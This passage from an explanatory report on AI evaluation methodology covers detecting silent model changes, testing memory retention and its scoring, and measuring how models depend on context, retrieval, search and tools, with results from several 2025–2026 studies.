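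They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed any. The researchers had no independent record to check these against, and the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes either didn't reply or wouldn't give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. This is a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, about one endpoint in 140 would change during a 72-hour delay and one in 60 during a week, so most short delay tests would not span a change. The true rate may be higher, because the strict threshold would exclude small changes.

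For this purpose the method is much better than a benchmark. In tests on models that the researchers had altered themselves, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They estimated that hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a test of 100 algebra questions. However, the method works only where the provider reveals log-probabilities. On one large gateway, 23% of the endpoints they could reach did so. It also doesn't show what changed or whether accuracy suffered. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens.

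Consumer chatbots may be less stable. Vasilyev identified three changes in a single month:

- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the date when its knowledge ended, instead of the usual January. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and its ratings of 15 hypothetical reforms were lower.
- Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chat product. The comments became three to four times longer and the stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale, while the main visible sign was a renamed option.
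- On five of the seven days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral ratings. Vasilyev found no cause.

Vasilyev noticed these changes only afterwards, in the data. The ratings have no correct answers, so they can't show whether the chatbots got better or worse. But a delay test that started during the Opus episode and finished after it would have found a change in a model that had not learned or forgotten anything.

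Testers can also see a silent change where there was none. Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function on two consecutive days. The first day's version passed all their tests and the second day's failed one, which they took as a sign that the provider's infrastructure had changed. But they also found that identical prompts sometimes passed every check in one run and failed in another, so chance explains the single failure just as easily. They could have distinguished the two explanations by generating the function twenty times on each day.

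### Memory features and outdated facts

A product's memory feature can add notes from an earlier conversation to a session the evaluator thinks is clean. This usually hides a drop in performance, because the notes supply what the new session was meant to remove. Vasilyev used temporary chats to prevent this. An evaluator can also check for it by planting an invented fact, such as a code word for the pump, in the first session and asking for it in the second. If the system produces the code word, the session wasn't clean. Other notes may have come through even if it doesn't, so it is safer to use the API and send no stored conversation. The memory feature should stay on when the test measures how well a system retains what someone taught it, because the feature is then part of the system being tested.

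Facts also go out of date. A frozen model that names Opus 5 as Anthropic's newest Opus model was right on 21 September 2026 and wrong the next day, when Opus 5.5 came out. To detect this, the evaluator can mark the answers from both sittings against both dates' answer keys. If the second set of answers scores lower only on the newer key, the facts have changed. An evaluator who isn't testing knowledge of current affairs should choose questions like the pump problem, whose answer doesn't go out of date.

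Over a longer delay, an evaluator who writes new questions for each date may also end up with harder ones. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, account for this by dividing an old model's accuracy on later data by the accuracy of a model trained on that later data. Suppose a model from 2024 scores 80% on questions about 2024 and 60% on questions about 2026. If a model trained in 2026 gets only 66% on the 2026 questions, the old model reaches 60/66, or 91%, of the newer model's accuracy, and most of its 20-point drop comes from harder questions. They worked with school portraits and satellite photographs, where they could train both models in the same way. Commercial language models released at different times usually differ in many other respects, so for them the ratio is only a rough guide.

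### Running the test

An evaluator who wants to retest a frozen model after a delay can proceed as follows.

1. Pin the version by requesting a dated model name. Providers can point a general name at a new model, and Kaplan cites a study in which ChatGPT-5, tested twice through the same general name two months apart, reversed its balance of helpful and harmful behaviour.
2. Log every full request and response, with the time, model name, temperature, reasoning setting, tools and order of the questions. Turn memory off, and save any conversation that the test will reuse.
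3. Run the baseline at least twice on the first day, once in the original order and once reshuffled, to measure the noise floor.
4. Interleave old and new runs. Give half of the problems, chosen at random, on Monday and again on Thursday, and the other half on Thursday and again on Sunday. On Thursday, alternate between the two halves.
5. Run the same problems on the same days on a local control, which is an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on the evaluator's own machine, with the software and settings fixed. A copy on a commercial service won't do, since 34 of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected affected open-weight models.

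Suppose the model scores 80% on the first half of the problems on Monday and 66% on the same problems on Thursday. If it scores 65% on the second half, which it is given for the first time on Thursday, the delay can't have caused the drop, because there was no delay for those problems. If the local control's score also fell, the evaluator should look for an error in the prompts or the marking. If the control's score stayed level, the hosted service has probably changed, and the Monday and Thursday scores come from different systems.

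## Temporal delay with a system that is taught something

A system that saves what people tell it can lose some of that information over time, even though waiting can't change what a frozen model knows. Suppose a depot manager tells an assistant that the depot's new pump, Heron, moves 157 litres a minute, and that the depot rounds every volume down to the nearest 50 litres. A week later, the manager asks how much Heron moves in 31 minutes. Multiplying gives 4,867 litres, so the right answer is 4,850. To answer reliably, the system must have kept both the pump's flow rate and the rounding rule.

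### Teach, wait and retest

An evaluator can run this as a test in five steps.

1. Test before teaching. Ask about Heron in a clean session. Any right answers come from guesswork or earlier knowledge.
2. Teach the fact and the rule, with the system's memory switched on.
3. Test at once, both in the same session and in a new one. In the same session the lesson is still in the context window, so a right answer shows only that the system understood it. The new session shows whether the system stored it.
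4. Let other sessions intervene, including some about other pumps.
5. Retest in a new session. Use new wording, and include questions that need the rounding rule without mentioning it.

In Reynolds's proposed protocol, the immediate test takes place during the teaching session, so his results can't show whether a system never saved the lesson or saved it and later lost it. The extra test in a new session distinguishes these cases.

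During a test, the system may also save the evaluator's questions and its own answers as notes, which would help or mislead it on the next test. The evaluator can prevent this by restoring a saved copy of the memory after each test, or by using different items for each delay. Running a second copy of the system through the same intervening sessions without the lesson also helps. If that copy knows Heron's rate, the information came from somewhere other than the lesson.

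### Hours or experience

Reynolds measures his three delays in clock time, while Hendrycks and colleagues measure theirs by how much the system experiences in between. In their storage tasks, the evaluator shows the system several fictional people, a phone number, a 3,000-word story or an invented cipher, then asks about it after "48 hours' worth of experiences". For some preferences and procedures, the interval is a week's worth. These phrases don't specify an amount of text, so an evaluator has to choose an amount and report it.

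Psychologists have two main explanations of forgetting in people: memories fade with time (decay), or other material learned earlier or later makes them harder to recall (interference). In a 1924 experiment, John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach had two students learn lists of nonsense syllables and then either sleep or stay awake. The students remembered more after sleeping than after the same number of hours awake, which is hard to explain if time alone causes forgetting. Sleep may also strengthen memories, so the experiment doesn't rule out decay.

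The case for interference is stronger with software. A note in a database doesn't change over a week, and neither do weights that nobody updates. But a note becomes harder to use when a search also returns similar notes, when the software merges it into a summary, or when a later note contradicts it. Training on new material can also overwrite what earlier training stored in the weights. The exception is software that discards or downgrades old notes on a schedule. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists this kind of decay among the ways to manage stored memories.

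Interference can also act within minutes. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) taught models something, then gave them distracting text before testing them. Scores dropped sharply as that text grew from about 200 tokens to about 500, and levelled off beyond that.

An evaluator who waits 72 hours while the system sits idle has therefore mostly tested whether its storage still works. It is better to vary the elapsed time and the number of sessions separately. One copy of the system can sit idle for a week while another goes through 80 sessions in an afternoon. If only the busy copy forgets Heron, the cause is interference. If the idle copy forgets too, the evaluator should look for an expiry rule.

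### Scoring retention

Reynolds's durable learning index, or dCSI, divides each later score by the score just after teaching and counts any ratio above 1 as 1. It then averages the ratios over the delays and over the items:

dCSI = average over items and delays of min(1, later score ÷ score after teaching)

Suppose the evaluator asks for Heron's rate in ten wordings. The system gets all ten right after the lesson, then 8, 6 and 4 at the three delays. The ratios are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.6. On the rounding rule, it gets 8 out of 10 after the lesson, then 8, 6 and 4, so the ratios are 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which average 0.75. The dCSI for the two items is 0.675. For comparison, Reynolds suggests as a rough guide that people might retain 85% of such material after a day and 70% after a week, but he gives no source for these figures.

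The index ignores what the system could do before the lesson. Suppose it answers half the questions on some item correctly before teaching, 90% straight after, and half again a week later. It has retained nothing, but its dCSI is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, which Reynolds would read as roughly half. A frozen model with no memory at all goes back to where it started, so its dCSI is simply its score before teaching divided by its score after. A better measure is the share of the gain that survives:

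retention = (later − before) ÷ (after − before)

This gives (0.5 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 0. The formula can be unreliable when the lesson had little effect. An item that goes from 0.85 to 0.90 and then to 0.80 has a retention of −1, although the changes may all be noise. Adding up the gains over all items before dividing avoids most of this problem.

Capping each ratio at 1 also pushes the index down. Suppose the system's true score on two items is 0.8 throughout, but by chance one item measures 0.9 and then 0.7, and the other 0.7 and then 0.9. The first ratio is 0.78 and the second is capped at 1, so the dCSI is 0.89 even though the system forgot nothing.

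Reynolds also excludes items whose "baseline accuracy" is below 0.1 or above 0.95, but he doesn't make clear whether he means accuracy before teaching or straight after it. If he means before, the lower limit excludes every wholly new fact, including Heron's rate, and these are the best items for the test. If he means after, the upper limit excludes everything the system learned perfectly. His reasons for the two limits suggest different baselines. He wants the lower limit to avoid dividing by a tiny, noisy number, which makes sense for the score after teaching, and the upper limit to exclude what the system already knew, which makes sense for the score before.

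The evaluator can apply the upper limit to the score before teaching and the lower limit to the score after. They should also report how many items the lower limit removed, because a system that learns 5 facts out of 100 and keeps all 5 would get a perfect score.

### Where the system keeps the lesson

The same right answer about Heron can come from three places, and they fail in different ways.

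| Where the lesson is | How to take it away at the retest | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Restore the weights from before the lesson | Later training gradually overwrites it |
| Stored notes | Disconnect the store | A search misses the note, or finds an outdated or competing one |
| Long context | Open a new session without the earlier text | It disappears once it no longer fits in the window |

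Han and colleagues add that a long context window or a retrieval system isn't a reliable long-term memory by itself. A reliable memory also needs a way to decide what to save, when to update it, how to settle contradictions and what to delete.

The evaluator should therefore report two scores for every retest, one with the store on and one with it off. If the system scores 0% before teaching, then 90% later with the store on and 0% with it off, the improvement depends entirely on its notes. If it still scores 60% with the store off, the weights have changed or the session wasn't clean. The store has to stay on during the lesson and the intervening sessions so that the system can save notes to use in the retest.

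Reynolds's protocol uses fresh sessions without tools or scaffolds, so it measures only the system's score with its store off. Yet he gives his imaginary retrieval system a dCSI of 0.74, which a frozen model could reach without its store only if it had known most of the answers before the lesson. Hendrycks and colleagues require external tools such as internet search to be off, but don't say whether a product's own memory notes count as a tool. A system with a good memory file could score zero or well above zero, depending on how the evaluator interprets that rule.

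### What tests of memory have found

In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) came closest to a full retention test. They used dialogues from eight users in HaluMem, a benchmark that gives each user more than a hundred sessions and about a million tokens of conversation. After every session, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights for that user, on top of an open model with nine billion parameters, to try to make the model answer without notes as it would have with them. They compared this with a system that kept notes and retrieved the five most relevant ones for each question. They asked each question in the first session where it had an answer, then again every 20 sessions.

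| Sessions later | Questions | Weights | Retrieved notes | Weights checked against notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,438 | 59.9% | 47.8% | 66.1% |
| 20 | 1,052 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 56.2% |
| 40 | 803 | 36.0% | 42.2% | 51.6% |
| 60 | 593 | 33.6% | 42.3% | 50.9% |
| 80 | 364 | 32.4% | 40.1% | 48.4% |

The weights did better at first but had fallen behind the notes after 20 sessions. Long contexts failed more abruptly. With the raw dialogue in the context window, performance collapsed by 40 sessions, when the relevant part no longer fitted. A condensed version lasted until 60. The last column shows a combined system, which answers from the weights, checks the answer against the notes, and answers again from the notes if they don't support the first answer.

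As the weights lost facts over the 80 sessions, invented or wrong answers rose from 33% to 55%, while failures to answer rose only from 7% to 13%. An evaluator who recorded only accuracy would miss this difference, which matters to a depot manager who might act on a false pump rate.

These curves need two corrections. Only questions from a user's early sessions can come up again 80 sessions later, so the last 364 questions aren't a random sample of the original 1,438. Following the same 364 throughout would give a cleaner curve. Also, 339 of the original questions (23.6%) ask about something the user never mentioned, and the right response is to say so. An untaught model that refused every question would get all of these right. If their share was the same among the last 364, the weights retained (32.4 − 23.6)/(59.9 − 23.6), or 24%, of what the lessons added. Dividing the later score by the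 first one, as dCSI does, gives 54%. For the retrieved notes, the figures are 68% and 84%.

ImplicitMemBench tests whether a model applies a lesson without a reminder. In one type of item, the model learns an unusual rule from one to three examples, reads 10 to 15 turns of misleading material, and then gets a new case. In another, something goes wrong several times after the same cue, and the model must avoid the problem when the cue returns. A third type measures whether an evocative passage influences the model's later creative writing. Only the first attempt counts. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.3%. Models did much better at adopting a preference (75.0%) than at suppressing a habit (17.6%).

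Qin and colleagues report that five doctoral students scored 100% on everything. On the creative items, the students can't have been scored on the same scale as the models, because the highest band on that scale ends at 95. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. More importantly, each item is about 500 tokens long and takes place in one conversation, so the lesson is still in the context window when the model is tested. The models therefore failed to use information they still had. Adding one memory system raised the overall score by 3.9 points, while adding another lowered it by 2.1 and cut the score on learned rules from 51% to 27%. A depot assistant could similarly have the rounding rule in its notes and still not apply it.

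*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PraxisMemBench, a benchmark that is closer to ordinary use. It follows 20 fictional users through 25 sessions each, in which an agent does tasks such as ordering food or posting messages. Most tasks require both personal memory, such as a colleague's new diet, and procedural memory, such as the agreed way to post an update. Later requests leave these details out. Whatever the system saved, right or wrong, carries over to the next session.

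When given exactly the right memories, the agent completed 83.9% of the tasks that involved operating applications. Otherwise, the best result was 37.9%, with a memory manager that the researchers had trained for the purpose. The agent completed 22.4% with Claude Code's built-in memory and 21.5% with the history in a long context. When the necessary information was more than a week old in the story, the score for using it fell by 30 points with a long context and by 15 to 18 points with two retrieval systems. In an audit of three systems, the share of failures caused by missing information fell from 40% in early sessions to 27% in late ones. In the other failures, the system either didn't connect the pieces it had or retrieved something that didn't apply, which looks like interference.

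The published comparison has no run with the memory switched off. The gap between 83.9% and 22.4% shows how much better the memory could be, but it doesn't show how much of the 22.4% the memory contributed, because some tasks may succeed without it.

### Whether notes count as learning

Hendrycks and colleagues call retrieval a contortion and suggest that real long-term storage might be a module, such as an adapter, that keeps adjusting the weights in response to experience. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares today's systems to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* also favors learning in the weights, because people compress what they experience, which helps them generalize, whereas a record that only grows neither compresses experience nor helps with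 generalization. The same essay says that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing goes to serving users, and that the model learns nothing from it.

However, the essay also suggests that the weights might never need to change if a context window could hold six months of work, which is how long new employees often take to become useful. Transformer quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Han and colleagues point out that notes also have practical advantages over weights, because people can inspect, correct and delete them much more easily.

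The two sides disagree mostly about whether notes can carry skills that nobody wrote down. Fang and colleagues have some evidence from questions that required applying what the model knew about a user to something new. Learning in the weights scored 44.1% on these questions at first, compared with 35.4% for putting all the notes in context and 22.5% for retrieving notes. That supports the argument for compression, but after 100 sessions the score for the weights had fallen to zero. At least with this method and a fairly small model, learning in the weights generalized better than notes but did not last as well.

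For the manager's purposes, an assistant that reliably looks up Heron's rate has learned it. But someone who claims the model itself learns from experience needs its score with the store turned off, preferably on problems the lesson didn't spell out.

### Learning in deployed systems, and what it costs

As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have announced a general model whose weights change as customers use it. According to Transformer, developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, and Claude's apparent memory of a user comes from a separate database. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning, the ability to keep adding knowledge without losing earlier knowledge, would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. In late November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) still described training and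 then freezing as normal. Downes was commenting on a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a model that adjusts its own weights. Fan and colleagues tested the model by giving it a damaged version to repair, which is a different problem from remembering what a user said.

Some companies retrain specialized models on records of their use. Datawizz (2026) advertises a service that turns users' corrections into training data and checks each update before release. The model stays fixed between updates, so a retention test should record which version answered at each stage.

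Keeping weights fixed has advantages even where changing them is possible. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust a model partly because what worked yesterday should work today. A model that learned continuously might behave differently for each user, and malicious users could teach it to misbehave.

The older worry is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys earlier abilities. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences of 5 to 15 classification tasks. With no protection for earlier tasks, accuracy on a task rose by an average of 87 points when the model was trained on it, then fell by 88 points by the end of the sequence. Average accuracy at the end was 11%, compared with 96% for models trained on all the tasks together.

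The researchers then froze everything except the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into an answer, and retrained that layer on the tasks. Accuracy rose from 11% to 75%. With methods that replay old examples or train the model to imitate an earlier version of itself, the same step closed 96% to 99% of the gap to joint training. Much of the old skill was therefore still in the model, but the output layer no longer used it. The forgetting still matters, because without this retraining, which used examples from the old tasks, a user would have got 11% accuracy.

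Besides replay, researchers try to limit changes to important weights or add new capacity for each skill. Replay can preserve outdated facts. When Fang and colleagues retrained a model on its saved answers, accuracy after 100 sessions rose from 27% to 32%, but the model did much worse on facts that had since changed, because the old answers taught it the old facts again. A retention test should therefore include some updates. For example, if the manager later says that Heron now moves 149 litres a minute, the system should no longer answer 157.

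If the system updates its weights, the evaluator should also run the 400 rate problems before the lesson and at the final retest. If the score falls from 80% to 60%, the evaluator should run the problems the same day on a copy saved before the lesson. If the copy still scores 80%, the product and the marking haven't changed, and the system has lost some of its arithmetic while learning other things.

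## Removing context and retrieval

An evaluator gives a system a 100-page contract and asks how much notice the customer must give to end it. The answer is 90 working days, because page 62 requires 90 days and page 4 defines "days" as working days. The evaluator then cuts the contract to its first ten pages to test how much the system depends on its context. The system can no longer answer, but neither could a lawyer without page 62, so the evaluator has learned nothing about how well the system reads contracts.

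Cutting the context can remove information the task requires, such as those two passages, or help the system might not need, such as a summary at the front or a note on how termination clauses usually work. Only removing the help tests dependence. Reynolds's instruction to cut the context window to 10% of its maximum doesn't separate the two. A 200,000-token window would shrink to 20,000 tokens, while a 100-page contract might need 65,000, so the result would depend on which pages the software happened to drop.

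### Cutting context without deleting the answer

One procedure keeps the needed passages and removes the rest.

1. Ask someone who knows contracts to mark every passage the answer depends on, including definitions and cross-references.
2. Make a ten-page version that contains the marked passages, in their original order, with some of the text around them.
3. Ask a second person to answer from the ten pages. If they can't, something necessary is missing.
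4. Run the system on both versions.

This changes the length as well as the help, so the evaluator also needs a version that replaces the summary and the note with neutral text of the same number of tokens and leaves everything else in place. The scores below are invented, and each is an average over many contracts.

| Version | Needed passages | Summary and note | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
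| Original | Present | Present | 100 pages | 84% |
| Same length | Present | Replaced | 100 pages | 76% |
| Short | Present | Removed | 10 pages | 88% |

Replacing the summary and note lowers the score from 84% to 76%, so they contribute 8 points. Shortening the contract then raises the score by 12 points, to 88%. Someone who compared only the original with the short version would see a 4-point rise and might conclude that the summary and note were useless.

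A version without the needed passages is also worth running. The right response is then that the contract doesn't specify the notice period. If the system still answers "90 working days", it guessed, it saw the contract in training, or the answer was also in the summary.

### Full, degraded and none

Reynolds imagines two systems that both score 80% with their aids intact. The contorted one falls to 45% when the aids are degraded and 20% when they are removed, while the compensated one falls to 70% and then 65%. He classes a system as compensated if it loses under 20 points at each step, and as contorted if it loses over 30 at the first step or collapses almost completely at the second. These cut-offs easily separate his two examples, but the size of the first loss depends on how badly the evaluator damages the aids. He suggests corrupting or deleting 30% of the entries in the retrieval database,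 limiting the context window to 20% of its maximum, or substituting weaker tools.

Suppose a system answers only from its database and scores 80% with it and 0% without it. If each answer depends on one entry, corrupting 30% of the entries lowers the score to 56%. This 24-point loss falls between the cut-offs even though the system depends entirely on its database, and only the second step reveals that dependence. Suppose another system depends entirely on facts spread evenly through a full context window. Cutting the window to 20% of its length lowers the score from 80% to 16%, a loss of 64 points. Part of the difference between Reynolds's two systems could therefore come from damaging one aid much more than the other. Testing several levels of damage, such as 10%, 30% and 50% of entries, would help. The cut-offs also don't account for a system's starting score, so a system that scores 18%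 with every aid can fall to 0% and still lose fewer than 20 points.

A more basic problem is that some questions can't be answered without looking something up. For example, nobody knows the flow rate of a newly installed pump until they see its data sheet. A test of such questions will classify every system's retrieval as a contortion, while a test of common knowledge will make almost any system look robust. The evaluator should sort the questions into these two groups beforehand, report the results separately, and check whether the system reports that it lacks information when it has no way to get it.

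Reynolds also predicts that disabling retrieval will lower a compensated system's score on long-term memory retrieval by fewer than 10 points, and a contorted system's by more than 30. His own compensated system loses 15, so it doesn't meet that standard for compensation. He would treat it as evidence against his account if systems with low scores on his stability indices lost little, or if systems with high scores collapsed. The choice of tasks could decide the outcome, because Hendrycks and colleagues include both fluency and precision in this domain. A database helps a great deal with obscure facts but hardly at all with a fluency task such as listing words that share a feature.

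### Search on and off

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked five commercial models 200 questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from two days in November 2025. As far as the researchers knew, the models' training data ended before those two days. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option for not having enough information. Each model answered once with its vendor's web search available and once without. The table shows rounded news results for three of the models.

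| Model | Search | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | On | 83% | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | Off | 37% | 14% | 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | On | 83% | 2% | 16% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Off | 24% | 7% | 70% |
| Mistral Small | On | 42% | 11% | 47% |
| Mistral Small | Off | 39% | 18% | 43% |

Removing search from GPT-5 mini would lead to opposite verdicts depending on the questions. Its score fell 46 points on the news questions, which looks like contortion. But it got 99% of the common-knowledge questions right without search, so search could have added at most one point there.

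Accuracy alone also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. Without search, GPT-5 mini got more questions right than Grok 4 Fast, but it also gave about twice as many wrong answers, while Grok usually declined to answer. Right answers don't show that the models knew the news, either. When the five models answered without search, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, probably because some questions contained enough hints for an informed guess.

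Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, so its three-point loss doesn't show that it could compensate for losing search. When it did search, it was right in 38 of 39 cases. An evaluator who doesn't log whether a system uses an aid can wrongly conclude that the system didn't need it. The log needs checking too, because a defect in the test software recorded a search by Gemini 2.5 Flash on every question. For Mistral and two other models, the software also used an extra step to extract the answer when search was on, so the two conditions differed in more than search.

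*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested models with search on and off, in both the API and the chat product. The interface and the search setting together affected the models' responses in ways that accuracy didn't capture, so a result from the API may not hold for the chat product.

The right questions depend on the claim being tested. To measure what is in a model's weights, an evaluator can use the factual questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). Models score almost perfectly on these with tools, and their scores differ only without them. To measure search skill, the evaluator needs questions that the model can't already answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes this as hard to guarantee for models with different training data, and instead uses obscure subjects and questions that require several facts.

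*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows how much prior knowledge can contribute to scores on a search benchmark. It first tested models without tools on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The paper then introduced 335 human-written questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days, and no model reached 2% on these without tools. With tools, 11 models scored between 28% and 43% on the new questions, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved about 30% of each set, so the new questions don't seem to be harder to research.

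*REDSearcher* (2026) treats the gain from switching tools on as the better measure of search skill. But a system that already knows many of the answers has less to gain. On BrowseComp, search added 28.5 points to MiniMax M2.5's score and 49.4 points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, which was only 20.4% without tools. The gains were much closer as a share of the questions each model had missed without tools, at 51% and 62%.

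### Missing, irrelevant and false documents

A retrieval store can keep running while it lacks a document, returns the wrong one or contains errors. *LiveBrowseComp* tested the first case by deleting every document that supported the right answer and leaving irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% without search. The degraded search was therefore worse than none, contrary to the assumption in Reynolds's protocol that a degraded aid still helps.

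The researchers concluded that fruitless searching kept the models from giving answers they would otherwise have given. This is plausible, but the score counts abstentions as failures, so some of the fall may have come from models that sensibly declined to answer when they found no evidence.

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) recorded abstentions separately. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query, and they controlled whether the document was relevant, whether it was accurate and whether its source looked trustworthy. They tested 12 systems on 400 questions. Half came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from Wikipedia, and half from BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions are much harder to answer from memory.

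SpiqaDR, a small search agent, was worse at rejecting false documents than irrelevant ones. It abstained on 38% of questions when every document was irrelevant and on 15% when every document was false. Evaluators should therefore test deleted, irrelevant and false entries separately. Human reviewers judged the supposedly accurate documents inaccurate in 13 of 69 checks, so those documents may also have contained errors.

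### Length when the needed text is present

Long contexts can lower scores even when they contain everything the system needs. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. All three researchers work for Chroma, which sells retrieval software and benefits if long contexts look unreliable, but other researchers have found similar losses. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both lengths got worse at answering questions about documents when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, with a median loss of 10.4 points. Most models also invented answers more often about things that weren't in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3% to 12%.

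These losses could come from length itself or from distracting content. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the two causes by putting the needed information at the start, the question at the end and filler in between. With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the information exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower. When they masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it, accuracy at adding up a few variables still fell from 97% to 47%. Larger commercial models were less affected when the filler was blank space. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.

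*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that length is to blame and rejects masking as a way to isolate its effect. With neutral filler, four of five small open models stayed 97% to 100% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them did so up to 32,000. The share of the model's attention that stayed on the needed text explained 35% to 58% of the variation in losses, while length explained only 2% to 8%. This may be compatible with Du and colleagues' finding, because the models they tested had to solve problems with information, whereas these had to find it. An evaluator can try both neutral filler and competing filler, such as termination clauses from other contracts.

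Removing context can raise a score by removing distractions or just by shortening the input. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B copy the relevant text into a new, short prompt before solving mathematics problems. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Long searches can also make models stop too early. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), four leading models gave up or gave wrong answers they were unsure of long before their context windows were full, even on fairly easy questions. Keeping the context shorter helped because the models then continued searching. In *FronTalk* (2026), which tests web development over long conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 did better with a smaller context window, even one of only 10,000 tokens. That result comes from only 12 conversations. Many of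 the models in these studies are also no longer current, so evaluators should measure the effect of length on their own system.

### Two systems that score about 80%

Two of the systems that Rousseau and colleagues tested were almost equally accurate when every document was sound: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort, and Search-R1, an open model with 7 billion parameters trained to search. In the table, "no answer" includes abstentions and runs that reached the limit of 100 searches.

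| Condition | GPT-5 mini: right / wrong / no answer | Search-R1: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| All documents sound | 81% / 12% / 7% | 80% / 20% / 0% |
| About half false | 68% / 18% / 14% | 51% / 49% / 0% |
| All false | 31% / 33% / 37% | 11% / 90% / 0% |
| No search | 34% right | 16% right |

Based on the first row, a firm whose documents are always accurate and relevant has no reason to prefer either system for accuracy. Search-R1 would be cheaper to run because it used about a third as much computation, counting both tokens and searches.

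If some of the documents might be false, GPT-5 mini is the safer choice. Search-R1's wrong answers rose from 20% to 90% as the documents got worse, and it never abstained when they were false, so it seems to accept most of what it retrieves. But GPT-5 mini led by 17 points with half the documents false and by 18 points with no search, so its lead may come from being able to answer more of the questions unaided. The table therefore doesn't show that it is better at weighing conflicting evidence. The BrowseComp-Plus questions would give a fairer comparison, because neither system could answer more than about 2% of them unaided.

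Reynolds's cut-offs don't settle whether either system's search is a contortion. If the half-false condition counts as degraded, GPT-5 mini loses 13 points and then 34, while Search-R1 loses 29 and then 35. Neither system keeps both losses under 20 points, neither first loss exceeds 30, and it is unclear whether 34% or 16% counts as near-total collapse. Separating the questions is more informative. Without search, GPT-5 mini got 66% of the HotpotQA questions right but only about 2% of the BrowseComp-Plus ones. Search adds to what the model knows on HotpotQA and supplies nearly all the necessary information on BrowseComp-Plus.

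A fall in score can also be a sign of caution. When the documents were accurate but seemed to come from websites known for misleading or fake news, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 81% to 68%, while Search-R1's barely changed. The share of GPT-5 mini's runs that reached the search limit rose from 2% to 16%, which accounts for the whole loss and suggests that it kept looking for a better source. Continuing to search lowers accuracy when a disreputable site is right, but it is useful on the open web, where such a site is more likely to be wrong.

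## Removing tools and agent software

A commercial assistant that answers the pump problem may have a calculator, web search and a place to run code. Agent software may also plan the work, retry failed steps and keep notes. An evaluator can remove each of these aids separately, but one that remains may do the same job.

| Aid | How to take it away | What may take its place |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator or code execution | Delete it from the list of tools | Each other, or arithmetic written out in the answer |
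| Search | Block both searching and opening pages | Code that can reach the internet |
| File access | Block it and paste the necessary text into the prompt | Code that can read files |
| Planning loop | Use a plain loop that takes one action at a time, with the same tools | Plans the model writes unprompted |
| Retries | Allow one attempt at each step | Retries built into the provider's software |
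| Memory files | Start each task with an empty file | The conversation history |

Developers usually remove all tools and agent software at once. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the limit of expert knowledge, they publish one score with tools and one without. R&D World (2026) and Vellum, a software vendor, collected these scores from the developers' documents.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
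|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

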